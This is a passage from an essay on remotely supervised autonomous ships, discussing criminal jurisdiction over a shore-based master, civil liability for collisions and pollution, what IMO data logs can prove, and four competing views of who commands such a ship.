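Moving the master ashore affects who can bring charges. After a collision on the high seas, Article 97 of UNCLOS allows only the flag State and the master's own country to prosecute the master. If the control centre is in a third country, police there could easily reach the master, but that country could not prosecute. If the collision happens in another country's coastal waters, that country may be entitled to prosecute but would have to request the master's extradition, though it could still detain the ship.

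Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while some civil claims require only a fairly simple causal link. A master who had no time to act should therefore have a good defence to a criminal charge. But tracing responsibility back to earlier decisions can also count against a master. If the master knew that the ship might give only two minutes' warning and took charge anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the fault lay in accepting the voyage.

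### Who pays

Neves da Luz stresses that the Code does not settle civil or criminal liability, which national law and other treaties govern. But he thinks the way governments apply the Code may influence what people regard as reasonable conduct. An owner who ignored its provisions on warning time might then find it harder to deny negligence, even while the Code is voluntary.

The shipowner is the most likely to pay. For pollution by a ship's fuel, an international convention of 2001 makes the owner liable without proof of fault. For collisions, under a 1910 convention, the ships share the losses in proportion to their faults. If the container ship turned too late and everyone involved had acted carefully, lawyers could argue over whether there was any fault to share. A court might find the owner at fault for using software that had not been tested enough. The owner may be able to limit the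 total payment under a separate convention.

The contract between the owner and the software supplier may cap what the owner can recover. An injured fisherman has no contract with the supplier and would normally have to prove negligence. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products should make some of these claims easier, because it treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. It is due to apply to products sold from December 2026. The directive covers injury but not property used only for work, so the fisherman could not use it to claim for his boat.

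None of this identifies the commander, since insurers can settle a claim without asking whether the master could have affected the manoeuvre.

### What the log can prove

Whether the master had a real chance to intervene is partly a question of fact, which a log can help answer. IMO wants the stored data to be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including what remote operators did and how the software made its decisions. The data on board should survive an accident, the control centre's storage should be tamper-proof, and investigators should receive the data on request.

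Suppose the container ship fails to turn and sends its first alert when the other ship is 1 mile away. They will collide in about three and a half minutes, but an operator needs 6 minutes 10 seconds under the earlier time budget. Investigators could tell from the log that nobody ashore had a fair chance. If the same alert had come at 6 miles and the operator had acknowledged it and done nothing, the log would be evidence against the operator. Investigators could also rerun the encounter in a simulator, trying an override at each successive minute, to find how late one would still have worked.

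But a log records some decisions much more clearly than others. It shows who clicked "accept" and exactly when, while the decision that the ship should refer an object to shore only when the confidence score is below 0.8 may appear only in another company's design file from three years earlier. Anyone who read only the log after an accident would see the master's part in it and miss the engineer's, and the master would take the blame for both. The record should therefore include the software version, the settings in use, who chose them and what was on the operator's screen.

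IMO provides for the flag State and investigators to obtain the data but does not mention the master, who may need the log more than anyone if prosecuted. The employer who holds it may prefer the master to take the blame. The 30-day minimum storage period is also short for near misses, because a pattern of late warnings may take months to notice.

### Four answers

One view is that the master ashore commands the ship. The law gives the master authority and responsibility, and a good control centre provides the means to exercise them. The master can reject the route, order the ship to slow down or turn back, suspend autonomous navigation and have an operator take over. Few masters have ever done more than this on a quiet passage. Command covers the voyage as a whole and has never required a person to choose each turn.

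A master ashore may be able to direct the ship over the next few hours but not the next few minutes. When a small wooden boat appears a mile ahead, nobody ashore can take over in time, and no officer is on board to do what the master would have wanted. The master may have chosen to send the ship there, which is some reason to say they command it, but whether the ship turns matters more to the people in the boat.

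Sceptics can reply that such a master commands in name only. Jokiranta quotes a 1957 US appeals court ruling that a master is "not one in name alone" but the commander in fact. Someone might watch six ships without having chosen any of their settings, and have thirty seconds to object to each proposal. That person would mainly provide a name for a certificate, so that the owner can satisfy Article 94 and a court has somebody to question. Calling this command would also make it easier to blame the master for a system that others designed.

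This description fits a bad arrangement, but not every master ashore. A master who has a single ship, ten minutes' warning and a say in how closely it passes other vessels can change what the ship does. Such a master may go for weeks without intervening and still have the power to do so. If command depended on using that power, a master with excellent officers would have less command than one with poor officers, because good officers need correcting less often.

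A third answer is that command has moved to the company and the designers. Months before the voyage, they settle much of what masters used to put in their standing orders and decide what the ship does if nobody replies. The passing distance they choose determines how far the ship turns, so its behaviour tracks their reasons. Mandrioli reports that some scholars would even accept the programmer of a fully autonomous ship as its master.

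But setting limits is different from giving orders. A shipyard that fits a small rudder limits every turn the ship makes, and the drafters of COLREG shaped the turn in the crossing encounter. Neither commands the ship. The designers may not know that it has sailed, and they cannot tell it to stop. The objection is weaker against the company, which may employ everyone in the control centre and whose managers can telephone the centre during the voyage. If those managers routinely overrule the master, they have taken over part of the command, whatever the safety manual says about the master's authority.

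The last possibility is that the ship has no commander, at least while its software is choosing the manoeuvres. Nobody then has all three parts of command, which are authority, responsibility and control. The master has the authority and the responsibility, but the software controls the ship, and the designers who made the important choices are no longer involved. The software cannot be the commander, because it cannot answer to a court or refuse an owner's order on grounds of conscience. Calling the master the commander would then hide the fact that the ship has none.

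This answer is hard to dismiss for a ship that has lost its link and is following a fallback plan that the master did not help choose. As a general account, it gives too much weight to short intervals without control. When the steering jams on an ordinary ship, nobody can steer it for several minutes, but the master is still in command, calling the engine room and warning other ships. A master ashore who can prepare for a loss of control and act as soon as it ends is in much the same position. If the master can do neither, the ship is without a commander for longer than the encounter lasts.
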